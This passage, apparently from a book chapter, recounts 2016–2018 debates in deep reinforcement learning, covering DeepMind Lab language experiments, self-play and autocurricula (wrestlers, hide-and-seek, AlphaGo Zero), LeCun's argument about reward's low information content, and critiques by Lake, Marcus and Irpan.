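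In the first, simpler experiment, the agent stood in a room with two objects and received one of 59 words, which might name a shape, a colour, a pattern or a comparison such as "larger". It earned +1 for walking to the right object and −1 for walking to the wrong one. When trained with reward alone, it learned nothing in millions of episodes.

Hermann and colleagues then also trained the network to predict the next frame from the current frame and the chosen action, and to guess the words of the instruction from what it saw. With these two tasks, plus UNREAL's reward prediction and value replay, the agent learned fastest. This is an awkward result for a lab that expected so much from reward, because in this experiment the agent didn't learn without prediction. But the agent still had to move around to collect the data, and reward still determined which object was correct.

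Three further experiments tested what the agent had learned:

- **Speed.** Hermann and colleagues taught 20 new shape words to agents that already knew 20 words, two words or none. An agent with two words learned notably faster than one with none, so much of the early effort had gone into learning to see and steer. Learning also seemed to speed up as the vocabulary grew.
- **New combinations.** They held back about a tenth of the possible pairs of colour and shape. The agent could follow these instructions if it knew both words, even when it had met the words only in pairs. It applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, but "lighter" and "darker" to new colours less reliably.
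- **Harder layouts.** One agent had to handle three kinds of instruction, including "pick the red object next to the green object", in two rooms joined by a corridor. It failed when it started there from scratch. An agent that had first mastered a single room went on to solve the larger layout.

The new combinations are the most impressive result, because they show that the agent had not memorised a separate response to each phrase. But the agent learned words only as descriptions of things to walk up to. A follow-up study in the Lab, *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), acknowledges that knowing a word's meaning involves more than picking out the right object. An agent that finds a pencil on request doesn't know what pencils are for. DeepMind returned to instructions in virtual worlds on a larger scale with its SIMA project, and *Scaling Instructable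 Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) cites the work of Hermann and colleagues.

### Doom and Minecraft

Two other 3D platforms had appeared earlier in 2016. In *ViZDoom*, Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) at Poznan University of Technology turned the shooter Doom into an environment because Atari games are two-dimensional and look nothing like the real world. They had considered Quake III but rejected it, partly because it had no scripting, which DeepMind added for itself. Doom's great advantage was speed. It ran at nearly 7,000 small frames a second on one processor core, 200 times the speed of normal play.

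In their harder test, an agent had to survive in a maze with an acid floor by collecting medical kits and avoiding poison. Standing still scored 284, and the maximum was 2,100. After 29 hours of training, the agent averaged about 1,300, but it often turned back and forth on the spot. Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018) reported in *ViZDoom Competitions* on the 2016 and 2017 contests between bots that saw only the screen. They concluded that reinforcement learning could produce capable Doom players, but that none could yet compete successfully with people.

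Microsoft's Project Malmo used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build what they like. In *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016) also aimed at AGI. They wanted tasks that ranged from navigation and survival to collaboration and problem solving, a broader list than DeepMind's four families. Beattie and colleagues claimed that the Lab had richer visuals and more natural physics than either rival.

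### Legg's forecast and Gwern's criticism

Legg, who helped create the Lab, had expected AGI to come from a combination of RL, brain science and faster computers since before DeepMind existed. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of December 2009, he predicted that the fastest supercomputers would reach 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. He concluded that computing power would no longer hold AGI back and that the main problem was finding the right algorithms. Neuroscience encouraged him about these because the brain appeared to learn from reward by a method that RL researchers already used, correcting each estimate using the next one. He took this as a hint that RL belonged in an AGI design. He put the most likely date for roughly human-level AGI at 2025 and the mean at 2028, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036.

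Legg had described where this might lead in a talk in London that October. According to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), he assumed that by the early 2020s powerful desktop computers would be common, researchers would have strong algorithms for deep networks, and science would understand the brain's reward learning fairly well. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get time on supercomputers.

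In 2023 the essayist Gwern Branwen credited Legg with being nearly alone in judging deep learning's prospects and timing correctly, but thought half of his reasoning had been wrong. As Gwern tells it, DeepMind planned to combine modules from neuroscience and RL into an AGI as computing power grew. Researchers have since forgotten or abandoned most of the neuroscience-inspired work, and the transformer, the network design behind current language models, owes very little to the brain. Gwern's own view, the *scaling hypothesis*, is that intelligence comes from simple units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on a very large scale.

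Gwern is right about the modules, but the criticism is less fair to Legg's forecast. In the 2009 post, Legg called the cortex the hard part and expected neuroscientists to be of little help with it for at least five years. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce a substitute, powerful generative models. Language models are generative models, though not of the kinds he listed. The scaling hypothesis is also compatible with using rich simulated worlds, since "diverse experience" could come from a simulator as well as from text. Legg has hardly changed his predicted date. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now gives even odds that by that year an agent will be able to handle the mental tasks most people typically perform.

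### Did maze skills add up to anything more?

In 2011 Legg told an interviewer that he would be convinced AGI was getting close if a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw input and carry its understanding from one game to another. UNREAL made substantial progress on the first ability, but it couldn't demonstrate the second because Jaderberg and colleagues trained it from scratch on each game and level. Nine of the 13 Labyrinth levels were mazes, so the average of 87% mostly measures navigation.

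UNREAL's Atari scores show that a technique that helped in 3D mazes also helped in flat arcade games. That is a point in favour of building demanding worlds, but only the learning method was general. The researchers applied it in both settings, and the agent used nothing it had learned in the mazes to play Atari.

Hermann and colleagues came closer, since their agent carried skills from one room to two and from known words to new ones, but the objects, the controls and the form of the instructions stayed the same. Neither team reported a stronger test, such as training an agent in mazes and then measuring whether it learned an unrelated task faster than an untrained agent.

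DeepMind later judged the Lab excellent for learning to navigate but poor for learning common sense, such as how objects move and affect one another (Carter, Sanchez and colleagues, *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence*, 2020). The Lab's agent was an orb that collected a melon by floating into it, so it never learned that melons roll. The original case for the Lab had depended on the physical richness of the world in which animals learn, and DeepMind adopted Unity, a commercial game engine, partly to get more realistic physics.

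## Competition as the teacher: self-play and autocurricula

Someone had to write every level of DeepMind Lab, and an agent that had mastered a level had little more to learn from it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director, thought competition would remove this limit, because agents that learn together keep making the task harder for each other. He explained the idea to Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, in 2017 emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* during a legal dispute with Musk.

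On 12 June, under a heading that called self-play "a key path to AGI", Sutskever described training in multi-agent environments as "magical". He wrote that agents of equal ability always give each other the right level of challenge, whether they are children or superintelligences. An agent can win only by outsmarting opponents that are also improving, so all of them must become more intelligent "without bound". He also valued self-play for getting "something out of nothing", since a game with simple rules can require an immensely complex strategy.

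In his email of 12 July, Sutskever wrote that he expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, one overnight experiment might use enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", if researchers had the right algorithm. He thought they would find it within 2–4 further years of experiments in a "competitive multiagent simulation", which means 2023 to 2025 at the earliest. He admitted that several key ideas were missing, such as how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, but he believed that researchers would find them once their hardware could run big enough experiments in 7 to 10 days.

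In the same email, Sutskever also expected robotics to be completely solved within three years. He was arguing for a larger budget, including an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, so he had a reason to sound optimistic. However, he made much the same case in public.

### The analogy with human evolution

In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture at MIT in February 2018, Sutskever based his hopes partly on a theory of how people became intelligent. He thought the human brain had grown quickly over the past two million years because our ancestors' survival had come to depend less on lions and tigers than on their standing in the tribe. When the main challenge is other creatures with large brains, a slightly larger brain helps a lot. As support, he cited a paper in *Science* that found similar behaviour in social apes and social birds, although their brains are built very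 differently.

He said that if self-play succeeded, it should lead to a "society of agents" with language, negotiation, trade, politics and a justice system. OpenAI's Dota bot had gone from random play to beating the world champion in about five months. He speculated that if general intelligence could emerge in such a society, and progress there was as fast, the agents' abilities would also rise very rapidly.

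Sutskever also had an economic argument for self-play. Data were hard to get, but computing power was becoming cheaper, and self-play turns computing power into data because every extra hour of computation produces new games to learn from. In a talk that spring, he asked whether self-play could lead all the way to AGI and called the question speculative (*Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*). He was a little more careful in public than he had been with Musk. The abstract of another talk, *Meta Learning and Self Play*, referred only to "a potentially indefinite incentive for improvement".

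### How self-play works

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner:

1. The policy network starts with random settings, and a copy of it takes the other side.
2. The two copies play a large number of games.
3. Each game ends with a reward, for instance +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Nobody marks individual moves as good or bad.
4. The learning algorithm makes the winner's actions more likely and the loser's less likely.
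5. An updated copy replaces the opponent, and play resumes.

Self-play is much older than deep RL. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used it to learn backgammon in 1992. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues credited TD-Gammon as the first program to play the game competitively with human experts.

Sutskever's claim about the right level of challenge has a simple mathematical basis. Many RL algorithms change the policy in proportion to surprise, the gap between the result and what the algorithm expected. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let p be the learner's chance of winning. The algorithm then expects a result of p, so a win is a surprise of 1 − p and a loss is a surprise of −p. The average squared surprise is the variance of the result:

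p·(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·p² = p(1 − p)

At even odds this is 0.25, its maximum. For a learner that wins 99% of its games it is about 0.01, so an average game provides only one twenty-fifth as much signal, and the learner has to play about a hundred games to see one defeat. A learner that loses 99% of its games gets equally little signal because it rarely sees a win. Self-play keeps p near one half at every level of skill, which no human coach could do for millions of games.

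But an even match doesn't guarantee that the players can learn anything. The result of a coin toss also has a variance of 0.25, and practice doesn't improve it. An even match also doesn't help two beginners who are too weak ever to score, because they get no more feedback than the Atari agent did in Montezuma's Revenge.

### Going round in circles

A more serious weakness appears in games where no strategy beats all the others, such as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each new version of an agent trains only against the latest one:

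- Version 1 always plays rock.
- Version 2 learns to beat it by always playing paper.
- Version 3 learns to beat version 2 by always playing scissors.
- Version 4 learns to beat version 3 by always playing rock, just as version 1 did.

Version 4 is identical to version 1 and loses to version 2, but the training record looks like steady progress because each version beats the one before it. Leibo and colleagues described this as a curriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". This repetition can happen in any game where strategies beat each other in a cycle, if the agent forgets how to beat opponents it no longer meets.

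The usual remedy for this circling is to keep old versions and train against them as well. In fictitious play, each new version learns the best reply to the average of all earlier opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the share of each move in the growing pool then approaches one third, a mixture that no opponent can exploit. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Reaching it ends the circling but also the learning, because rock-paper-scissors has no better strategy to find.

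Researchers still use this remedy. *RoboStriker* (2026) describes humanoid robots that learn to box through a neural-network form of fictitious play. Self-play teaches them only tactics, and they choose among movements that a separate network learned beforehand. An earlier *RoboStriker* paper (2026) reported that this combination won consistently in a tournament among eight methods.

### Simulated wrestlers

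In 2017 OpenAI had put more of the burden on competition. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, with Sutskever among them, asked whether self-play could teach bodies to move as well as it had taught programs to play board games. They built two bodies in a physics simulator, a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints and a humanoid with 17, and put them in four contests:

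- a race in which each agent has to reach a goal line behind the other
- a version of the race in which one agent only has to block the other
- sumo, in which an agent has to knock its opponent down or push it out of the ring
- a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper

A win brought +1,000 and a loss −1,000, while a draw in sumo counted as a loss for both. A humanoid that moves at random falls over and almost never wins, so Bansal and colleagues added a temporary reward, s, for basic skills such as standing and walking forward:

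reward at each step = α·s + (1 − α)·(the result, if the match has just ended)

The weight α on the temporary reward fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agents depended on this reward for only the first 10–15% of their training. Bansal and colleagues had described self-play as "a perfect curriculum", but they found the temporary reward crucial for early learning in these contests.

The later behaviour came mainly from competition. Humanoid sumo wrestlers took up a stable fighting stance and used their heads to knock opponents over. One learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Kickers moved quickly left and right to fool the goalkeeper. None of these moves had a reward of its own. Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that kept the temporary reward throughout, and these lost by a clear margin to agents that had stopped receiving it. In sumo, the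 agents that kept the reward had learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring.

The choice of opponents made a large difference. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo wrestlers against four selections of earlier opponents and then had the resulting agents fight each other. Their average win rates, with draws counted as no win, were:

| Training opponents | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
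| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of all versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half of all versions | 63% | 36% |
| All versions since the start | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version gave the worst result for both bodies. For the humanoid, including opponents from the start of training also worked poorly. Bansal and colleagues suggested this was because early humanoids can't stand and lose within a few steps, whereas an ant that moves at random is still a decent opponent in a small ring. In the formula above, p is close to 1 against a humanoid that falls over by itself, so the agent learns almost nothing from the match. The pool needs versions old enough to prevent circling, but adding older versions makes the matches more one-sided. The right balance differs from game to game, and the researchers had to find it by experiment.

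Long training also made agents so specialised against one opponent that they did badly against others. Bansal and colleagues trained three policies at once and matched them against each other at random. This produced much stronger humanoids but made little difference to the ants.

They also tested a humanoid wrestler on a different task, standing alone in the ring while a simulated wind pushed it. At the weakest force it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while an agent that had only learned to walk lasted 179. At the strongest force the figures were 123 and 95. The wrestler's balance was therefore useful without an opponent, although the new task resembled its sumo training, which consisted largely of being pushed. Sutskever had hoped for more, and told the ScaledML audience that nobody had yet taken an agent out of self-play and fine-tuned it for a useful task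 that researchers couldn't otherwise solve.

### Invented languages and shared prey

The language project in Sutskever's June email used cooperation instead of competition. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, argued that a program trained to imitate human text learns the statistical patterns of language but not why language exists. They wanted agents to invent a language because the agents needed one.

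The agents were coloured particles on a flat surface with a few landmarks. Each had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to a certain landmark. All agents shared one reward, so they did best when everyone's goals were met. At each step, an agent could move and send one of up to 20 symbols, which had no meaning at the start. Sending a symbol carried a small penalty.

The agents developed separate symbols for actions, landmarks and particular agents, and combined them. With two actions, three landmarks and three agents, there are 18 possible requests. Agents could use one symbol for each request and stay within the limit of 20, but by combining symbols they need only eight. They usually sent the symbol for "go" first, because the listener could start moving before it received the destination. If there was only one landmark, the agents developed no word for it. When Mordatch and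 Abbeel took the symbols away, the agents pointed, or led or pushed each other to the goal.

Those results are impressive for agents that had no human text to learn from, but they give little support to the idea that complex behaviour can arise from nothing. Combinations emerged partly because Mordatch and Abbeel penalised large vocabularies and trained the agents on many different situations at once. They also rewarded agents for predicting each other's goals. They made the whole simulation differentiable, so the training algorithm could calculate exactly how a small change in the policy would affect the shared reward, instead of relying on trial and error. They could do this because they had written the simulated world of particles themselves, but it is not possible in most commercial games.

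DeepMind studied agents whose interests partly conflicted. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game named Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a third player, the prey. A wolf can catch the prey alone but risks losing the carcass to scavengers. If both wolves are nearby when the prey is caught, they can guard the carcass better, so both receive a larger reward.

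How much the wolves learned to cooperate depended on the size of the bonus for a joint capture and how close the second wolf had to be. The researchers then treated whole policies as moves in a simpler game and recorded how well cooperative and selfish policies did against each other. Depending on these settings, the results matched one of three standard problems in game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfishness is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the stag hunt, cooperation is the better choice only if the other player cooperates too. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way.

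These findings complicate Sutskever's answer at MIT to a question about whether agents would benefit from cooperative games. He expected cooperation to be the winning strategy in any sufficiently open-ended game, and so to emerge "whether we like it or not". In Wolfpack, agents cooperated to the extent that the designers had rewarded cooperation. The same learning algorithm produced better or worse partners in slightly different environments, so putting agents together does not by itself determine what they learn.

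### AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence for getting something out of nothing came from DeepMind in October 2017. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any human games at all, through a loop:

1. A network looks at a position, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A tree search explores the suggested lines and usually arrives at a better move than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays complete games against itself in this way.
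4. The network trains on those games. It learns to suggest the moves that the search chose and to predict the eventual winner.

A better network then guides the search to better moves, which provide better training material. Most self-play agents have to find improvements by varying their actions at random, but AlphaGo Zero could find them by looking ahead, because a program can use the rules of Go to compute the exact result of each move.

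As Leibo and colleagues recounted, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, standard sequences of moves that human players had developed, and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations. AlphaZero, a related program, went through phases of preferring particular chess openings. This forgetting was harmless, presumably because the programs had found something better. But even strong Go programs can form a cycle, in which each program tends to beat the next and the last tends to beat the first. Leibo and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis that found such a cycle among versions of AlphaGo and an older program, Zen, so no single ranking described who would beat whom.

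AlphaGo's skill had started with human examples, which was a strong objection to using it as evidence for self-play. AlphaGo Zero removed that objection by learning without them. It confirmed Sutskever's claim that simple rules and enough computation can produce extremely complex play. But it learned only Go, which a program can simulate perfectly and score without dispute, unlike most tasks people do for a living.

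### The theory of autocurricula

In 2019 Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind turned the idea that agents teach each other into a theory. They began with a person playing Go alone, placing black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and once the player finds it there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones makes it a game that has occupied people for millennia.

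Joel Leibo and his co-authors thought their own field was in the position of the lone player. They said research with DeepMind Lab and ViZDoom had fallen into a "solipsistic trap", because agents could become only as clever as their worlds required, and people had to build each new world by hand. They called this bottleneck the "problem problem". Leibo was well placed to make the criticism because he had also co-written the DeepMind Lab paper.

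Their solution was the autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that the learners generate themselves. An agent has to learn both which strategy to choose, such as attacking from the left, and the movements that carry it out. When one player changes strategy, the other has to find a new reply and learn the movements for it. An agent can't settle for a mediocre habit because the habit stops working, and it therefore discovers new behaviour without deliberately exploring.

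Whether such a sequence continues depends on the game and on what the learners remember:

- In a game with few strategies, the players approach a Nash equilibrium and the challenges stop.
- Where strategies beat each other in a ring and the players forget, the same challenges return again and again. A large and varied pool of old opponents helps to prevent this.
- With an enormous number of strategies, as in Go or chess, self-play does seem able to keep producing new ideas.
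- Competition becomes stronger if successful groups grow, because more players then share the same resources.
- Cooperation within a group can also generate new challenges. A village may hire a watchman to stop people overgrazing a shared pasture, but then the villagers have to agree on who pays him and who watches him.

The theory also applies to evolution, where it reveals a gap in Sutskever's analogy. Animals of many species compete within groups and against each other, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that their mechanism was not peculiar to humans. They suggested that humans differ in having an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets each generation add to earlier discoveries instead of repeating old cycles.

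If Leibo and colleagues are right, competition supplies the challenges, but agents also need a way to keep the solutions. A pool of old opponents provides this only partly. An agent that forgets how to beat them will lose, but it can't copy the technique from an agent that has mastered it, as a human learner can from another person. People also keep many of their solutions in writing, which the agents trained by self-play in 2017 did not use. Leibo and colleagues answered "Perhaps not" to their own question of whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to solve the "problem problem".

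### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI tested the theory a few months later. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of one to three hiders play against teams of one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, at every step, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

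Play went through six stages:

| Stage | Who adapts | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders | They build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | They drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | They move the ramps far away and lock them before building | 110 to 130 million |
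| 5 | Seekers | They climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders | They lock every box they aren't using | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, so the fifth, box riding, surprised them. It works because of a quirk in the simulator's physics that lets an agent push itself along even when its feet are off the ground.

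This is a clear example of an autocurriculum, since each invention created the problem that the next one solved. Baker and colleagues also compared competition with another method that needs no specified task, rewarding agents for reaching situations they had seldom been in. Those agents moved the boxes a lot when only box positions counted as new situations, but largely left them alone when every detail of the scene counted. Competition led agents to use helpful objects without anyone having to specify which details mattered.

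Reaching the fourth stage took 31.7 billion frames, over 600 times what DQN used for an Atari game. Training runs that processed too little data at a time never reached it. During training, the network that estimated future reward needed information about the whole scene, including what was hidden from the agents. Without it, play did not get past the third stage. All six stages appeared with random walls and changing layouts, but only two appeared with no walls and a fixed layout. This fits DeepMind's belief in rich environments as well as OpenAI's belief in competition, because the opponents could only use what the world contained. Baker and colleagues thought the number of possible strategies in their game was limited, so they did not expect a seventh stage.

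Baker and colleagues then gave the agents five new tasks with the same controls and kinds of objects, and compared them with agents trained by the novelty reward and with networks that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: returning to a starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents at keeping track of boxes that had gone out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around an object slightly more slowly than a network that started from scratch, even though hiders had practised this for hundreds of millions of games. In the tasks that involved arranging boxes, agents from the first stage, before any used tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. The researchers suspected that the networks had reused what they had learned about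 perceiving the scene, but that their building skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be useful elsewhere.

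## The rival view: learn to predict first

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued from 2016 on that reward gives a machine too little information to learn from. He thought a machine should first learn how the world works by predicting what it observes. Reward would later determine how the machine uses that knowledge.

### LeCun's cake

In March 2016, when AlphaGo was already certain to beat Lee Sedol, someone wrote on the news site Slashdot that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs. LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", according to Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing, and reinforcement learning (RL) as the cherry on top. Researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry, he wrote,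 but not the cake.

In slides from the following January, LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, put numbers on the comparison. They are in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely:

- RL gives the machine a few bits, and only on some trials.
- Supervised learning gives it 10 to 10,000 bits per labelled example.
- Predicting the next frames of a video gives it millions of bits per example.

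The amount of information matters because large networks have so many connections to adjust. LeCun quoted an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so setting them all would take roughly 10⁵ pieces of information per second. Only the senses deliver anything near that. LeCun concluded that predicting labels or future reward could never train a very large network, but predicting everything the senses take in might.

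### A ten-minute match in bits

Take a match that lasts ten minutes. If p is one side's chance of winning, the result carries this much information on average:

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The win-or-loss result of a match between equal players provides exactly 1 bit of information. If one side wins 99% of the time, the result provides only 0.08 bits, because it is hardly ever in doubt. Someone who did nothing but play such matches for 10⁹ seconds would collect fewer than 2 million bits.

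The screen provides far more. UNREAL, DeepMind's maze agent, received 15 colour pictures a second. Each was 84 × 84 pixels, with three colour values of 8 bits:

84 × 84 × 3 × 8 = 169,344 bits per picture

169,344 × 15 × 600 seconds = about 1.5 billion bits in ten minutes

Most of these bits repeat the previous picture. But even if the agent could already predict 99.9% of them, it would still have 1.5 million left to learn from.

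Text supplies an intermediate amount of information. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 15,000 bytes in ten minutes (a byte is roughly one letter). A network that OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict product reviews had an uncertainty of 1.12 bits per byte at the end of training, so it typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 46%. At that rate, ten minutes of reading supplies about 16,800 bits, compared with one bit from the match.

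Labs can turn computing power into data by running many matches at once, as Sutskever stressed, but this only narrows the gap. AlphaGo's value network learned from the results of 30 million games, which carry at most 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. OpenAI's review network trained on 38 billion bytes, which took a month on four graphics processors. At 1.12 bits each, those bytes carry about 1,400 times as much information as AlphaGo's results.

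### What the bits are worth

LeCun himself raised the best objection to this arithmetic when he warned in his slides that the millions of bits from prediction are "unreliable". Many walls and floors in UNREAL's mazes shimmered and pulsed. A network that predicts every pixel will use much of its capacity on the shimmer, while the single bit of reward always relates to something the designer cares about. The same problem probably hurt the agent that Jaderberg and colleagues trained to reconstruct its input.

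Games can also give more than one bit per match. AlphaGo Zero trained on the moves its search had chosen as well as on the winner. Picking one move out of 250 takes about 8 bits, so a game of 150 moves could supply up to 1,200 bits. UNREAL got extra information from its pixel-control task. Jaderberg and colleagues supposed that an agent able to control its future experience could achieve any goal, including goals it had not yet been given. UNREAL was a serious alternative to LeCun's view because the agent got this extra information by acting.

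LeCun had no working method for predictive learning. A video has many plausible next frames, and a network trained to minimise its error predicts their average, which is a blur. He hoped to get sharper pictures from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces predictions and a second learns to tell them from real frames, but he admitted that this was far from a complete solution. Text mostly avoids the problem because there are only 256 possible bytes, so a network can give each its own probability instead of blending them. LeCun was broadly right that prediction offered the most information to learn from, but he expected the breakthrough in video.

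LeCun still saw a need for agents. *Predictive Learning*, his keynote at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2016, presented predictive models as a necessary part of planning and RL. The system he sketched in his January slides was an agent with an objective. It would try out actions in an internal simulation of the world and carry out the one with the lowest predicted cost. Facebook also did RL research, and had won a Doom competition with it. LeCun objected to model-free RL, in which the agent learns what to do without learning to predict what will happen. He thought it worked in games but not in the real world because it needs too many trials, as he explained in an MIT lecture, *How Could Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans?* (LeCun, 2017). He later changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" learning, but his slides still allotted reward only a few bits (LeCun,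 2019).

### Nine hundred hours of Frostbite

Cognitive scientists at New York University, MIT and Harvard had already compared how much practice DeepMind's DQN and a person needed to play Atari games. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) used the example of Frostbite, in which the player hops between drifting ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. DQN had practised each game for about 924 hours and replayed each frame from memory about eight times, while the professional tester had practised for about two hours. DQN still scored less than 10% of what the tester did at Frostbite.

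Better versions of DQN soon reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but they still learned slowly, and one had reached only 19% after 116 hours. In an informal trial, two members of Lake's team watched an expert on YouTube for two minutes, and within 20 minutes of play both had beaten the tester's average.

Lake and colleagues also thought that DQN and people were learning different things. A person who knows Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, narrowly beat a friend, or explain the game to someone else. DQN would need retraining for each new goal, and even a change in the colour of the objects would ruin its play.

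Lake and colleagues argued that people come to a new game with "start-up software". Even infants know that solid objects persist and that other people have goals. People use this knowledge to build a causal model of the game, which lets them plan for any goal. Lake and colleagues did not fully side with LeCun, since they contrasted model-building with an approach that "treats prediction as primary", but by prediction they meant guessing labels and rewards. LeCun's world simulator is itself a model. The main difference is that he wanted the machine to learn it from observation, while Lake and colleagues took no position on whether the start-up software should be innate or learned.

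The comparison is obviously flawed, as one of their reviewers pointed out, because the human player has had years of experience with objects, screens and other games, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* made the same point with a story about someone who has never played any game and has to learn one from a friend who explains the legal moves but not the aim. After thousands of games, the learner just about manages to win. OpenAI had used similar reasoning to justify Universe, so the two sides agreed that agents needed prior knowledge but disagreed about where it should come from.

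Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind, including Legg and Hassabis, replied in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They accepted every ingredient on the list from Lake's group but wanted agents to learn their own models. Lake's group had written a program that could learn a new handwritten character from one example, because the researchers had told it that characters consist of pen strokes. Botvinick and colleagues doubted that anyone could write down such knowledge for conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They described a neural network that came close to matching the program after extensive pretraining. They asked why knowledge that a programmer installs should count for more than knowledge a network acquires for itself, adding that the programmer had also needed a kind of pretraining.

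This was a strong reply, and later language models have largely supported it. It was also a larger concession than it seemed, because if pretraining supplies the knowledge, games are only one possible source of it. Botvinick and colleagues also wrote, correctly, that the amount of data game-playing agents needed was already falling fast. Rainbow, a 2017 DeepMind agent, passed the human level on the median Atari game after about 83 hours of play, which the original DQN never did.

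DeepMind's researchers had singled out their Breakout agent's strategy of digging a tunnel through the wall. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus denied that the agent understood what a tunnel or a wall was. Researchers at the company Vicarious had tested DeepMind's A3C on slightly altered versions of the game, for instance with the paddle a little higher or a wall in the middle of the screen, and its play had broken down. Marcus wanted researchers to build more structure into their systems. In another essay that year, he argued that even AlphaGo Zero owed much to the tree search its designers had given it.

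### Three failures in ten

Alex Irpan, who worked on deep RL for robots at Google, wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) that when people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't. He estimated that he was right at least 70% of the time.

One of his examples was the task of balancing a pendulum, among the simplest in OpenAI Gym. He trained the same program ten times with the same settings, changing only the random numbers it started from. Seven runs worked and three failed, which counted as success by the standards of the field. In supervised learning, he would have taken that failure rate as proof of a bug, but in RL he could not tell a bug from bad settings or bad luck. He had once spent six weeks reproducing a result he had expected to reproduce in two or three. He cited *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson and colleagues,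 2018), which found that multiplying the reward by a constant could change an agent's performance a great deal, and that different implementations of the same algorithm gave different results.

Irpan suspected that scarce feedback was behind this. An agent that happens on a good action early gets useful data and improves, while one that doesn't becomes more and more confident that nothing works. He quoted an online comment that Karpathy had written while working on such agents at OpenAI. Karpathy blamed the trouble partly on "supervision bitrate", which was also LeCun's argument.

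Simpler methods often did better than deep RL. A standard tree search easily outscored DQN on Atari games. For simulated robots, software from 2012 could calculate good movements almost in real time with no training, while DeepMind had used about 6,400 processor-hours to teach similar bodies to run and jump. Irpan admitted that these comparisons were unfair, since the older methods could plan inside a perfect copy of the simulator and the RL agents could not. The comparisons are therefore weak evidence against RL, though they are good evidence that an accurate predictive model is valuable. The only clear practical uses of deep RL he found outside games were at Google, which used it to cut the power consumption of data centres and to design neural networks.

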